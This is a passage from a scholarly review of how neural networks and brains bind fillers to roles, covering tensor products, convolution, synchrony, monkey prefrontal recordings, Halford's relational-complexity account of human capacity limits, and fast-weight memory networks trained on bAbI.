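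The product may also serve different purposes. A fast-weight layer uses it to look things up, whereas Smolensky intended it mainly as a pattern of activity representing a whole structure that the rest of the network can process at once. For example, a network that stores a branching structure of symbols this way can find in a single operation where a given symbol occurs, without searching the branches one by one. A network could use the product for both purposes if the activity of some units set the strengths of some connections, as in a design by James McClelland that Smolensky discusses.

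### Convolution, synchrony and slots

Tony Plate's alternative combines role and filler by *circular convolution*, which compresses their outer product so that every binding is the same size as the vectors it combines. With the role (1, 2, 0) and the filler (3, 0, 1), the outer product has nine entries, in the rows (3, 0, 1), (6, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 0). Circular convolution adds these up in threes, along diagonals that wrap around the edge of the table, and gives (5, 6, 1). The result can be used in another binding, so the network can represent a sentence within a sentence without a larger array. But compression makes retrieval noisy, so the network needs a second memory of known items to identify the nearest match. Adding two facts together causes the same confusion as in Smolensky's scheme, because each binding still links only one filler to one role.

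Halford and colleagues, who favour a rival scheme, also doubt that convolution captures structure well enough. To make his system recognise that "Spot bit Jane, causing Jane to flee from Spot" resembles a story in which Felix bites Mort, Plate added "something one flees from" to the vector for Spot and "something bitten" to the vector for Jane. Halford and colleagues find this implausible for a sentence such as "Jane smiled at John, causing John to like Jane", since smiling isn't a lasting part of who Jane is. Their criticism applies to this way of comparing stories and doesn't show that convolution fails to bind items to roles.

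Another solution uses the timing of neural activity. In models by Lokendra Shastri and Venkat Ajjanagadde and by John Hummel and Keith Holyoak, the units for John fire at the same moments as those for the lover role, and the units for Mary fire with those for the beloved role at other moments. In a table of John's and Mary's activity with a row for each unit and a column for each moment, the entries are the sum of two outer products, one of John's activity pattern with his units' firing times and one of Mary's pattern with hers. The firing times therefore play the part of the role vectors in Smolensky's scheme. Halford and colleagues report that Bruce Tesar and Smolensky considered the two kinds of model formally reducible to each other for this reason.

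A synchrony model that already represents "John loves Mary" can easily add "John kisses Mary", because the kisser units can fire at the same time as the John and lover units. Adding "Tom loves Wendy" is harder. If "loves" has only one set of role units, the lover units must fire at one moment with John and at another with Tom, and the timing doesn't show whether John loves Mary or Wendy. The network would need a second set of units for "loves".

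The simplest alternative gives each role its own *slot*, a group of units that holds whatever fills that role. NETtalk, a 1980s program that learned to pronounce English, had seven input slots, one for each letter in a seven-letter window. Slots are a special case of Smolensky's scheme. With the roles (1, 0) and (0, 1), the first column of the matrix is a copy of John and the second is a copy of Mary. The roles (1, 1) and (1, −1) instead spread both fillers over all the units. Smolensky showed that the two kinds of network behave equivalently if every unit only adds up its weighted inputs, although damage to a few units affects them differently.

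Smolensky wanted roles to share units mainly because he thought neural networks get their power from representing each thing as a pattern over many units, and he wanted this to apply to roles as well as fillers. Another advantage is that shared units can receive any number of bindings one after another through the same machinery, whereas a network with separate slots usually needs separate machinery to fill each one. Smolensky thought human vision works like a network with shared units, because it seems to bind features to locations for only a small region at a time, taking about 50 milliseconds, yet maintains many more such bindings at once.

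### Sequences in the monkey prefrontal cortex

Remembering a list in order is a simple case of binding, in which the roles are positions in the list. *Reading positional codes with fMRI* reviews earlier recordings of neurons in the monkey prefrontal cortex that respond to a particular position in a learned sequence. A network also has to combine the position with the item, and *Geometry of sequence working memory in macaque prefrontal cortex* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2022) examined how neurons do this. Two macaques saw two or three of six locations on a ring light up in turn. After a delay of 2.5 to 4 seconds, they had to look at those locations in the same order. The researchers measured calcium signals, which rise when neurons fire, in 5,325 neurons across 33 small areas of the lateral prefrontal cortex.

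They analysed each monkey separately. For every neuron, they estimated how much each of the 18 combinations of location and position in the sequence contributed to its activity late in the delay. For each combination, they joined the estimates from all of the monkey's neurons into one vector. In the first monkey, the vectors for the six locations formed a ring in a plane for each position in the sequence. The planes for the first, second and third positions were nearly at right angles to one another. When the monkey remembered location 5, then 3, then 1, its neural activity was roughly the sum of the vectors for location 5 in the first plane, location 3 in the second and location 1 in the third. The second monkey's neurons showed a similar arrangement for sequences of two locations, but less clearly for three.

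Xie and colleagues conclude that the prefrontal cortex uses something like Smolensky's tensor products. Their estimates assume that the items' contributions add together, so a good fit can't show that they do. Better evidence comes from decoders trained to read out the location at one position in the sequence. These also worked on sequences left out of the training, on sequences of a different length, and on trials in which the monkey remembered that position correctly but made a mistake at another. The decoders did not pass all these tests in every recorded area.

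A memory that stored each whole sequence as its own unrelated pattern would not allow this. A product of all three locations, like Halford and colleagues', would also make it difficult, because the second location's contribution would depend on the first and third. But the monkeys never had to remember two sequences at once, which is the situation the larger product is meant to handle.

The recordings are also evidence against slots made of separate neurons. About 38% of the first monkey's neurons contributed to the plane for the first position, 34% to the second and 32% to the third, with considerable overlap. But the planes could be slots in the broader sense, like the roles (1, 1) and (1, −1), which keep two fillers distinct even though they share units.

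Each unit in Smolensky's scheme multiplies one entry of the filler by one entry of the role, so changing the position can only multiply the unit's responses to all six locations by the same number. Many of the monkeys' neurons behaved differently, preferring different locations at different positions. One responded most to location 6 when it came first, to locations 4 and 5 when they came second, and to locations 3 and 4 when they came third. A neuron that combined several of Smolensky's units could do this. But if neurons can combine the units freely, any code that adds a separate linear contribution for each position counts as a tensor product. Circular convolution also fits, because convolving the same filler with different random roles gives nearly orthogonal patterns in the same units.

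The monkeys' mistakes provide some evidence that the planes matter for behaviour. The planes overlapped slightly, most of all for neighbouring positions and towards the end of the sequence. When the monkeys recalled a location at the wrong position, they usually moved it to a neighbouring position, and they made more of these errors later in the sequence. Overlapping role vectors would produce this pattern, because looking up one position would also partly retrieve the location stored for its neighbour. The rings were also smaller for later positions, which the monkeys remembered less well.

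Synchrony alone would not explain these results. If the same neurons represented a location at every position in the sequence and only their timing differed, their average activity over a second would reveal which locations the monkey remembered but not their order. Xie and colleagues accept that a faster code in the timing of spikes could exist alongside the one they found. Calcium signals are too slow to reveal such a code, and would also blur lapses as brief as those Panichello and colleagues found. The code that Xie and colleagues found may not be universal, since the recordings from patients who remembered the order of four pictures showed no trace of that order.

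The planes may represent a plan of action rather than a memory of what the monkey saw, because the monkeys always had to look at the locations in the order shown. *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* interprets them as the expected or desired location at each future step. *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* simulates the same task as inferring a plan and holding it in memory. A plan still has to bind locations to steps, but it would be weaker evidence about how people remember who loves whom. Near-orthogonal subspaces also occur where no roles are involved. In *Minimally dependent activity subspaces for working memory and motor preparation*, Tang, Herikstad and colleagues (2020) found them for a remembered target and the movement towards it, so they may be a general way to keep different kinds of information from interfering.

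According to *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*, later recordings suggest that locations first enter a sensory subspace shared by all positions, then pass to the plane for their own position. This resembles Smolensky's argument about vision, in which a shared mechanism fills the slots.

In *A tale of two algorithms*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2025) propose that prefrontal working memory consists of "activity slots", subspaces that the brain can control. They relate these slots to episodic memory in the hippocampus through a mathematical correspondence between storing memories in activity and storing them in synapses. Smolensky's matrix is a simple example of such a correspondence, because the same numbers can be either the activities of binding units or the strengths of connections. The theory therefore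 offers a reason why a brain area could use the algebra of fast weights without storing anything in changed synapses.

Slots for the steps of a practised task might be less flexible than Smolensky's roles. *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* cites evidence that the subspaces for different steps depend on one another, and that correlations between neurons reflect the structure of the task even at rest. If "first" is a role in Smolensky's sense, its vector should be the same whatever item comes first in the list. Xie and colleagues tested only locations, and suggest trying letters or numbers next.

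## Tensor order as an explanation of human capacity limits

A network that stores "John loves Mary" as a product of three vectors needs a cube of numbers, and each further participant adds a dimension. Halford and colleagues proposed that this rising cost explains why people can think about only a few variables at once. Their argument has five steps:

1. The more variables a person has to relate in a single step of thought, the harder that step is. This number is the step's *relational complexity*.
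2. To relate n variables, the brain must represent the relation and every variable separately and bind them all together.
3. In a neural network, such a binding takes a tensor of order n + 1, with one dimension for the relation and one for each variable.
4. The number of units in the tensor is the length of the vectors raised to the power n + 1.
5. The brain has a limited supply of units, so people can relate only about four variables at once.

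The choice of a restaurant relates two variables if it depends only on how much money a person has. It relates three if the person also spends more on important occasions, and the occasion matters more when they have plenty of money. Hunger could be a fourth if it makes the person extravagant except when they are very poor. These influences interact, so the person can't consider them one at a time.

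The capacity limit does not apply to information that a person merely stores, like the 5 in the units place while adding the tens of 79 and 86. It also does not apply to the number of steps in a task. Counting the peas in a box takes many steps, but each one is easy.

With vectors of 16 entries, the costs are:

| Variables related | Example | Tensor order | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | John is happy | 2 | 256 |
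| 2 | John loves Mary | 3 | 4,096 |
| 3 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 4 | 65,536 |
| 4 | 2/3 = 6/9 | 5 | 1,048,576 |
| 5 | The boy the girl the man saw met slept | 6 | 16,777,216 |

Each extra variable multiplies the number of units by 16. Two separate two-variable relations would together require 8,192 units, less than 1% of the number required for a single four-variable relation.

Adding variables takes little extra time. Halford and colleagues calculate that if all the units work in parallel, finding a missing item takes at most two steps more than the tensor's order, or five steps for two variables and seven for four. Further facts require nothing extra, because the network adds them to the same tensor. The limit therefore applies to the number of variables, not the amount of information.

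### Counting the variables

A fact that mentions three things can have a relational complexity of only two. Suppose that John played tennis at the school, John played soccer at the park, and Mark played soccer at the park. One can split these facts into a list of who played what (John tennis, John soccer, Mark soccer) and a list of where each game took place (tennis at the school, soccer at the park). Joining the lists wherever the game matches gives back exactly the three original facts, so their relational complexity is two.

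Now suppose that Mark also played soccer at the school. This adds "soccer at the school" to the list of places, and joining the lists produces the false fact that John played soccer at the school. Splitting the facts by person or by place also produces false facts. Adding a third list, of who played where, doesn't help, because John did play at the school, though he played tennis there. One now has to consider person, game and place together, so the relational complexity is three.

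One could still reduce everything to pairs by giving each event a tag and pairing the tag separately with the person, the game and the place. Halford and colleagues reply that creating the tag already requires considering all three.

People can understand many things that involve more than four variables by *segmentation*, which means splitting a task into steps and doing them one after another. Adding 7, 8 and a carried 1 to get 16 relates four numbers, but someone who first gets 15 and then adds 1 never relates more than three. People can also use *conceptual chunking*, which means treating several variables as one. Speed depends on distance and time, but a driver can read 60 km/h off a dial as a single value. Physicists use speed in this way to define acceleration, and then acceleration to define force. However, to work out how the speed would change if the car covered the same distance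 in half the time, a person has to unpack the chunk and relate all three variables again.

In a commentary published with the 1998 article by Halford and colleagues, Juan Pascual-Leone objected that chunking and segmentation are loopholes, because whenever people succeed at a task that should be too complex for them, one can say that they chunked or segmented it. Halford, Wilson and Phillips replied in *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective When Assessments Are Based on Actual Cognitive Processes* that people cannot process interacting variables separately, and that the decomposition test shows which variables interact. They added that researchers should find out how people do a task before counting its variables.

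That requirement makes the theory testable but also hard to apply in advance. One example is the question "If five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow?" Numbering the days from Sunday turns this into x + 5 − 2 − 1 = 6, which has the same structure but is much easier to solve. John Sweller pointed out in his commentary that such pairs differ in difficulty because people have practised only one of the two kinds of problem. Halford and colleagues replied that the difference lies in planning, since people already know how to segment an equation but must grasp the problem about days as a whole before they can segment it. This explanation is plausible, but nobody could have derived it from the structure of the problems alone.

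### Tests on adults

The best-controlled test of the theory in healthy adults is by Maybery, Bain and Halford (1986). People read a statement such as "Tom is smarter than John" and signalled when they had understood it. They then read a second, such as "John is smarter than Stan", and combined the two before judging whether a third statement was consistent with them. At some point during the task a tone sounded, and they had to say "beep" as quickly as they could. The harder they were thinking at that moment, the slower their response should be. In a control version, the first two statements had nobody in common ("Tom is smarter than John", "Peter is smarter than Stan"), so there was nothing to combine.

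Each statement relates two people, but combining them into the order Tom, John, Stan requires relating three. People responded more slowly to the tone while working on the second statement, but not in the control version. Earlier theories attributed the difficulty of such problems to negative wording, as in "John is not as tall as Tom", but negative wording added less load than combining the statements did.

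Because the experiment included a control version, its result is good evidence that combining statements takes effort beyond reading and remembering them. But the experiment compared only two levels of complexity, so it can't show how steeply the load rises with complexity. Any theory in which building an ordered list takes effort would also predict the result.

Sentences allow a test with more levels. In "The boy the girl the man saw met slept", the man saw the girl, the girl met the boy, and the boy slept. An English speaker can't fill these five roles one by one because the verbs come only at the end. In 1994, Andrews and Halford asked people to rate sentences with one to five roles. Some had nested clauses like these, and others had clauses that people could process in order. Difficulty rose with the number of roles, and more steeply for nested sentences. People called only sentences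 with four or five roles incomprehensible. Five-role sentences accounted for 88% of these judgements, and nearly all of that 88% concerned nested sentences.

So people can cope with five roles if they don't have to fill them all at once. But the nested sentences also make people remember several similar nouns before it is clear what each one did, so interference between the nouns could explain the result too.

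Waltz, Knowlton and Holyoak reported a test that kept the number of items constant. They gave people two to four statements that one person was taller than another and asked them to arrange name cards in order of height. When the statements came in order (Bob is taller than Fred, Fred is taller than Sam), people could add one name at a time to the end of a chain. Patients with prefrontal damage could then order as many as five names and got more than 80% right, as did patients with temporal-lobe damage and healthy people. When the statements were scrambled, so that people had to consider two of them together, the prefrontal patients fell to chance, while the other groups still got more than 80% right.

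The two versions used the same number of names and statements, so the number of items can't explain the difference. The prefrontal patients also did better than the temporal patients on several tests of long-term memory, so they weren't worse at everything difficult. However, scrambling also rules out the easiest strategy, and the patients may have had trouble finding another.

The results of a later learning experiment didn't match what the theory seems to imply. In *How working memory capacity constrains the learning of relational concepts*, Chuderski and Chuderska (2013) analysed results from 237 people who tried to discover the rules behind strings of four letters. For OEEO, LSSL and BVVB, the rule is that the two middle letters match each other and differ from the two outer letters, which also match. They classed this as a relation between two things, because people can find it by comparing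 letters in pairs. Other rules required comparing three or four letters at once. The participants also did four complex span tasks.

On the letter strings, the correlation between success and scores on the span task with digits fell from 0.42 for rules relating two things to 0.37 for three and 0.30 for four. If nearly everyone can relate two or three things but only some can relate four, working memory should have mattered most for the rules relating four. The result better fits a model by Doumas, Hummel and Sandhofer, in which a person learning a relation needs two places in working memory for each role, so even a relation with two roles fills four places. It isn't clear evidence against Halford and colleagues, because they never made this prediction and because discovering a rule may place different demands on memory than using a familiar one.

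### Children and other primates

According to Halford and colleagues, children begin to handle relations with one variable at about one year of age, two variables at two years, three at a median age of five, and four at about eleven. In one of their tests, children learned that a red block goes above a green one and a green one above a blue one. They could build the tower one block at a time, but had to combine the two facts to say in advance whether red or blue would be higher. Children under five nearly always succeeded when they could use one fact at a time, but rarely when a single decision required both.

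Whether a scale balances depends on four variables: the weight on each side and each weight's distance from the centre. Comparing only the weights, or only the distances, involves two. Halford also used the theory to predict in 1993, before the data were in, that two-year-olds could make either comparison but could not take both weight and distance into account. A rival theory put the first successful judgements at three and a half or later. Halford and Dalton confirmed in 1995 that two-year-olds can make the simpler comparisons.

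Other researchers reported that three-year-olds could relate three things. Usha Goswami showed children three cups of different sizes, indicated one, and asked them to pick the cup with the same relative size (smallest, middle or largest) from another set. In the hardest condition, three-year-olds chose correctly 70% of the time and four-year-olds 86%. But Halford and colleagues calculated that a child who always picked the cup closest in absolute size would score 78%.

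Gentner and Rattermann avoided this problem by making the closest match in size the wrong answer. Three-year-olds were right 43% of the time and five-year-olds 82%. But when the experimenters called the three objects Daddy, Mommy and Baby, three-year-olds were right 84% of the time. Gentner and Rattermann concluded that the children had lacked knowledge of the relation rather than the capacity to process it. Halford and colleagues responded that a child can compare one object with the other two as a group, which relates only two things and gives about 67% correct.

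Grouping doesn't explain the 84% score, but the names might, since a child can match Mommy to Mommy without comparing any sizes. Without the names, the same children scored 57% on new objects. When children came back four to eight weeks later, they scored 62%, compared with 28% for children who had never heard the names. Learning the names clearly helped, but these later scores are still below what children could score by grouping, so they don't show that three-year-olds can relate three sizes at once.

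In the evidence that Halford and colleagues reviewed in 1998, other animals processed at most two variables. Premack showed chimpanzees a pair of identical objects and rewarded them for choosing another identical pair over a mismatched one. Only chimpanzees with language training succeeded. Some monkey species could match single objects, including objects they had not trained on, but this task involves only one variable.

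Pigeons seem to do better than this, because after learning to choose A over B, B over C and so on, they also tend to choose B over D, as if they had worked out the whole order. Chalmers and McGonigle argued from similar experiments with monkeys and children that simple serial processes are enough for such tasks. They added that, on Halford and colleagues' analysis, ordering eight items would mean relating eight things at once, which not even adults could do.

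In their reply, Halford and colleagues agree that animals can make these choices without representing any relation, because long training gives each item its own strength of preference. People who hear two statements once have no such preferences and must combine the statements. Ordering eight items never requires relating more than three at a time. For example, someone who knows that A is larger than B and C can choose between the orders ABC and ACB after learning that B is larger than C. They can then add the other items in the same way.

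### Why the limit should be four

None of these experiments depends on tensors. Relational complexity could explain them equally well if the brain bound variables in some other way. The tensor model matters because it is supposed to explain why there is a limit, but the rising cost doesn't by itself yield the number four. That depends on the length of the vectors and on how many units the brain can use for one relation, and Halford and colleagues don't derive either from measurements of the brain. With a supply of two million units, the limit could be almost anything:

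| Entries in each vector | Highest order that fits | Units used | Variables related |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 1,048,576 | 9 |
| 8 | 6 | 262,144 | 5 |
| 16 | 5 | 1,048,576 | 4 |
| 32 | 4 | 1,048,576 | 3 |
| 100 | 3 | 1,000,000 | 2 |

Heath and Hayes objected on similar grounds that the model describes the limit instead of explaining it. Halford and colleagues took the number four from experiments, most of them on how many chunks people can recall, scan or keep active. They also asked 30 academic staff and graduate students for the most complex statistical interaction they could interpret with confidence. Ten said two-way, 14 said three-way and six said four-way. A three-way interaction relates four variables, the three factors and the outcome they influence. The survey recorded only people's opinions of their own ability. Chuderski and Chuderska cite a better test from 2005, in which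 Halford and others had people interpret interactions and found that accuracy fell sharply at four-way ones.

Each additional variable requires 16 times as many units, which could explain why a larger brain would help so little. But this also makes differences between people hard to explain. Chuderski and Chuderska report that people can hold from about one to six chunks in working memory, and probably a similar number of bindings. If people differ as much in how many variables they can relate, someone who can relate five would need 256 times as many units as someone who can relate three.

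Halford and colleagues' own simulations suggest that the brain could manage with far fewer units. They took a tensor of order five with 16 entries per vector and deleted 93.75% of its units. This left 65,536, as many as in a complete tensor of order four, yet the network still reliably distinguished stored facts from others. After further simulations with up to 4,000 facts, they concluded that a network can lose 85% or more of its units without harm.

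They regard this as evidence for a soft limit, where performance gradually worsens as people try to relate more variables. But they also found that the fewer facts a network stores for its size, the more damage it can withstand. A complete tensor of order five with 16 entries per vector has room for 1,048,576 facts, one for each unit. A person comparing two fractions needs to hold only one or a few. Most of the exponential growth in units therefore adds storage that working memory doesn't use.

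A network that binds fillers to roles needs far fewer units than the tensor. It can store each fact in separate units to prevent confusion about who loves whom. A fact with four variables then takes 16 × 4 = 64 units, and a fact with five takes 80. By Halford and colleagues' own count, which includes the units needed to find and retrieve a fact, a memory for ten facts with four variables would take about 800 units. It would need fewer units than the tensor until it held about 16,000 facts.

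Tony Plate, who developed the convolution scheme, made a similar point about long-term memory. With 1,000 relations and 1,000 possible items in each of three roles, there are a trillion possible facts, but a person who learned one every second for a century would know only about three billion. Plate also suggested how a network with roles and fillers could have a soft limit. If the network adds several bindings together in one vector, they interfere with one another, so it can retrieve only a few reliably, though it could hold more if they were dissimilar. On this account, the number of variables is limited even though the resources required don't grow exponentially.

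In their reply, Halford and colleagues accept that such a network can represent relations if it has a suitable memory for whole facts. They prefer tensors partly because of the patients with brain damage. In their scheme, relations with two and three variables need different kinds of unit, so damage could affect either kind alone. They read the results as showing that prefrontal damage impairs the ability to combine two relations, and temporal damage impairs the ability to process a single one. But Waltz and colleagues reported that the temporal patients did well on both versions of the ordering task and did worse on tests of long-term memory. The results therefore don't favour tensors over roles and fillers, and Waltz and colleagues considered them neutral about how the brain represents relations.

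David Navon questioned whether units in a network are a scarce resource. A factory that moves workers to a new task loses them from the old one, but a unit in a network has fixed connections and a fixed function, so other tasks don't normally compete for it. If two tasks do use the same units, they will probably interfere with each other. Halford and colleagues answered that many of their experiments involved only one task, so interference between tasks couldn't explain the results. In reply to another critic, they wrote that load comes from the need to consider interacting variables together, "not from resource limitations per se". This reasonably explains why some tasks are harder than others, but without a shortage of units or some other limit, it doesn't explain why people can't relate more than about four variables.

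Models based on synchrony limit capacity in another way, because each variable needs its own moment in a repeating cycle of firing. The number of separate moments is the length of the cycle divided by the interval within which firing counts as simultaneous. If the cycle lasted 25 milliseconds and the interval 5 milliseconds, there would be five moments. Shastri and Ajjanagadde estimated about five, and Hummel and Holyoak four to six. If the relation takes up one of five moments, four are left for variables.

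This estimate is better than the tensor one in one respect, because it comes from timing rather than from experiments on capacity. It still isn't precise, because the network can represent the relation with an extra unit instead of a moment in the cycle, which would leave room for a fifth variable. Shastri and Ajjanagadde also thought that up to ten things could share a cycle if some confusion between them was acceptable. The two kinds of model agree on four only because Halford and colleagues had already taken that number from the experiments. They nevertheless took the agreement as a sign that the limit comes from relational thinking itself, since both kinds of model give each variable a separate dimension, in the tensor or in time.

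### Related variables and stored items

Cowan also puts the capacity of working memory at about four, but he counts the chunks a person can hold, whether or not they are related. Halford and colleagues connect the two numbers by arguing that chunks resemble variables, because both are independent units that can contain any amount of information. In the sentence "John played cricket at the Oval on Sunday", one can regard John, cricket, the Oval and Sunday as four chunks or as the values of four variables.

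Relational complexity can't explain why people forget items from long lists. In their reply, Halford and colleagues say that remembering a list in order relates only two variables, position and item, however long the list is. Remembering items in no particular order involves no relation between them. Experiments on how many items people can hold therefore don't measure how many variables they can relate, which also weakens the case for a limit of four variables.

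Two sets of equations show how the measures differ. The first is x + 4 = 7, x + 3 = 7, x + 4 = 8 and x + 3 = 8. The second is x + 1 = 7, x + 1 = 8, x + 1 = 5 and x + 1 = 6. Every equation has five symbols, but three numbers vary in the first set (x, the number added to it and the sum) and only two in the second, where the number added is always 1. Halford and colleagues expect the second set to be easier, but they offer this as an intuition, not a result. Even if they are right, someone who counts chunks could explain the difference by saying that people soon learn to treat "x + 1" as one chunk.

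Cowan welcomed the theory in his commentary but asked what causes the limit. Memory might be limited by speed, just as a restaurant may have only 50 seats because its kitchen can't serve more people in a reasonable time. His experiments with children suggested otherwise. Eight-year-olds paused for less time between words than four-year-olds when they recalled lists of similar length, but not when each group recalled the longest lists it could. The pauses therefore seemed to depend on how close the children were to their capacity. Halford and colleagues replied that either speed or capacity could be the underlying cause.

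The limit on working memory could explain the limit on relating variables more simply than tensor order does. To relate several variables, a person presumably has to hold all of them in mind. If working memory holds only about four chunks, people will be unable to relate more than about four variables, whether or not the brain uses tensors. The prefrontal patients show that people can lose the ability to relate things even when the number of items stays the same, but not that this ability has a separate limit in healthy people. To find such a limit, researchers would have to give people more variables to relate without giving them more to remember, for instance by keeping all the information in view.

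## Networks trained with third-order memories

In the tensor models of Smolensky and of Halford and colleagues, the researchers chose the vectors and decided which word fills which role. In *Learning to Reason with Third-Order Tensor Products*, Schlag and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a network to do both. The network reads a short story and stores the facts in a third-order tensor, with one dimension for an entity (a person, object or place), one for a relation and one for a second entity. The network updates the tensor with every sentence, so the tensor's entries are fast weights.

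For each sentence, small networks with slow weights compute two entity vectors and three relation vectors. Three operations then update the tensor. Suppose Mary was in the kitchen and has now gone to the garden. The *write* operation looks up where Mary is, removes the answer (the kitchen) and stores the garden instead, much as the delta rule would. The *move* operation stores the kitchen again under another relation, such as "was at". The *backlink* operation stores the new fact in reverse, so that the network can get from the garden to Mary. A three-sentence story could leave these changes:

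| Sentence | Write | Move | Backlink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary went to the kitchen | Mary, is at, kitchen | nothing to move | kitchen, contains, Mary |
| Mary went to the garden | Mary, is at, garden (replaces kitchen) | Mary, was at, kitchen | garden, contains, Mary |
| Mary took the milk | Mary, carries, milk | nothing to move | milk, carried by, Mary |

To answer "Where is the milk?", the network looks up "milk" with "carried by" and gets Mary, then looks up "Mary" with "is at" and gets the garden. It can make up to three such lookups in a row.

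The relation names in the table are only illustrative, because training determines what the vectors stand for. "Contains" would be a poor choice because no operation removes the link from the kitchen to Mary when she leaves. A relation that stays true, such as "visited by", would work better.

Schlag and Schmidhuber tested the network on bAbI, a set of 20 question-answering tasks with computer-generated stories. A single network trained on all the tasks got 1.3% of the answers wrong on average, compared with 6.4% for the best earlier network in their comparison. With a separate network for each task, the average error was 1.1%, while LSTMs had averaged 36.4%. These were excellent results in 2018, but the stories are very simple, and current language models can read far harder text.

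What the network learned is more relevant to the comparison with people. For one task, the vectors for the first entity fell into four nearly orthogonal groups, one for each entity, regardless of what else the sentence described. The relation vectors formed three looser groups, for moving somewhere, picking something up and putting it down. The network had therefore largely separated who was acting from what they did, as binding requires. The separation was imperfect because the second-entity vectors for the kitchen and bathroom fell into one group, and those for the garden and hallway fell into another.

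The network could also combine entities and relations in new ways. Schlag and Schmidhuber added five new names to the stories. During training, some of these names appeared in only a few of eight tasks, but the network still answered accurately when they appeared in the others. This is a modest form of systematicity, which Halford and colleagues consider central to relational thought.

### Chaining associations

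*Learning Associative Inference Using Fast Weight Memory* (Schlag, Munkhdalai and Schmidhuber, 2020) simplified the design. Its network combines an LSTM with a third-order memory and reads one word at a time instead of a whole sentence. At each word, the LSTM produces two keys and a value, and a single operation based on the delta rule stores the value under the product of the keys. To retrieve something, the network makes three lookups in sequence, using the result of each as one of the two keys for the next.

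In one story, Gertrude is a mouse and mice are afraid of wolves. When asked what Gertrude is afraid of, the network answered "wolf". The researchers compared each lookup with the keys stored at every earlier word. The first lookup mainly matched "gertrude" and "afraid" in the question itself, the second matched the statement that Gertrude is a mouse, and the third matched the statement about mice and wolves.

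Halford and colleagues would say that combining two statements like these means relating three things at once. The network instead reached the answer in steps, none of which needed a tensor of order above three. People may not reason this way, but the example supports Chalmers and McGonigle's objection that serial processes can be enough for some tasks of this kind.

For the main test, the researchers joined the bAbI stories into one endless sequence, so the network had to discard old facts. It answered 96.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 80.9% for an LSTM and 87.7% for Transformer-XL, an attention-based model. It also had less than a tenth as many trained weights as either. A version with only one lookup got more than 95% right, so chaining lookups added little to the overall score, though it helped with rarer and harder questions.

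Schlag and colleagues call their memory a primitive working memory, analogous to the human one, but the two works they cite give this little support. Spalding and Schlichting, in *Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Is Necessary for Normal Associative Inference and Memory Integration*, report that damage to part of the prefrontal cortex particularly impairs people's ability to link separate experiences through something they share. For example, someone who sees a woman with a baby, and later a man with the same baby, may infer that the adults are a couple. This inference chains two memories but doesn't require holding anything in mind for a few seconds. Tresp and Ma (2017), in *The Tensor Memory Hypothesis*, model episodic memory and general knowledge, and mention working memory only briefly at the end.

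### The same memory as a matrix

A third-order memory looks like a different kind of object from the fast-weight matrices in language models, but a matrix can do exactly the same job. Suppose the entity vector is (a, b) and the relation vector is (c, d). Multiplying every entry of one by every entry of the other and writing the results in a row gives a single, longer key:

(ac, ad, bc, bd)

A question contains an entity (p, s) and a relation (u, v), which give the query (pu, pv, su, sv) in the same way. The dot product of the key and the query is:

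acpu + adpv + bcsu + bdsv = (ap + bs)(cu + dv)

The first bracket is the dot product of the two entity vectors, and the second is the dot product of the two relation vectors. A matrix with these keys therefore returns each stored value multiplied by both dot products. The cube does the same, as in the earlier example of whom John loves. The argument holds for vectors of any length.

For example, let Mary be (1, 0), "is at" (1, 0) and "was at" (0, 1), and let the values for the garden and the kitchen be (3, 1) and (0, 2). The key for "Mary is at" is (1, 0, 0, 0) and the key for "Mary was at" is (0, 1, 0, 0). Storing both facts gives a matrix with the rows (3, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 2, 0, 0). Querying with the key for "Mary was at" returns (0, 2), the kitchen. The cube would contain the same eight numbers, arranged two by two by two.

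Schlag and colleagues use this equivalence in their network. Its memory is a third-order tensor with 32 entries along each dimension, and they describe and compute it as a second-order tensor, a matrix with 32 rows and 1,024 columns.

This weakens the inference from tensor order to a limit of about four variables. With vectors of 16 entries, the 65,536 units that Halford and colleagues' scheme needs to relate three variables can also form a matrix with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. The matrix has an order of only two but uses the same number of units, so order can't be the reason the relation needs so many.

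Halford and colleagues could reply that the computational demand remains, in the length of the key. That is true if the memory needs a separate, orthogonal key for every possible combination, but a working memory that holds a handful of facts doesn't have to keep every combination apart at once. In Schlag and colleagues' example, each key is a pair drawn from ten symbols, so there are 100 possible pairs. Products of vectors with ten entries provide 100 orthogonal keys. Placing the two vectors end to end gives keys with only 20 entries, so at most 20 of them can be orthogonal.

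Schlag and colleagues also tested smaller keys, made by placing the two vectors end to end. This reduced the memory from 32,768 numbers to 2,048, a sixteenth of the size. Accuracy fell by about five percentage points, with losses only on some of the more complex tasks. The LSTM may have compensated by producing vectors that already mixed entity and relation. Even so, a network can answer most of these questions without the full product of the two vectors. The researchers add that a memory with softmax would not need orthogonal keys.

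### A separate layer for working memory

*The Tensor Brain* (Tresp, Sharifzadeh and colleagues, 2020) starts from statements with a subject, a predicate and an object, such as "Jack knows Mary". All such statements could be listed in a third-order tensor, a three-dimensional array with a 1 for each true statement and a 0 for each false one. With 100 kinds of object and 70 predicates, the array would have 700,000 entries. The model gives each concept a vector and uses a neural network to estimate how likely a statement is to be true, without ever building the array.

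The model has four layers. The *sensory memory* layer holds input from the image, and the *representation* layer makes information available to the rest of the system. The *index* layer has one unit for each concept, and the *working memory* layer keeps track of what has already happened. The representation layer can hold only one thing at a time and has no memory of its own, so the model needs the working memory layer.

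Suppose a picture shows a person next to a surfboard. The model first processes the part of the image containing the person. The representation layer activates the index layer, which selects "person", and the vector for "person" then replaces the representation layer's contents. The working memory layer records this. When the model processes the surfboard, the representation layer receives input from both the image and working memory, so the choice of the second concept can depend on the first. The model selects the predicate "next to" in the same way.

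In Tresp and colleagues' experiments, the working memory layer is an ordinary recurrent layer of 500 units, not a third-order memory. The units have connections back to themselves, so the layer stores information as activation. Tresp and colleagues avoid multiplying vectors together partly because they think neurons can't easily do it. The same objection applies to the tensor products of Smolensky and Halford.

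Tresp and colleagues tested the model on 1,000 photographs in which people had labelled relations between objects. In one test, the model was given the two objects and had to predict the relation. The correct relation was among its top 100 predictions for the image 93.3% of the time, compared with 77.2% without the working memory layer. When the model also had to locate and label the objects, removing the layer reduced the score from 23.5% to 11.1%. They describe the results as preliminary.

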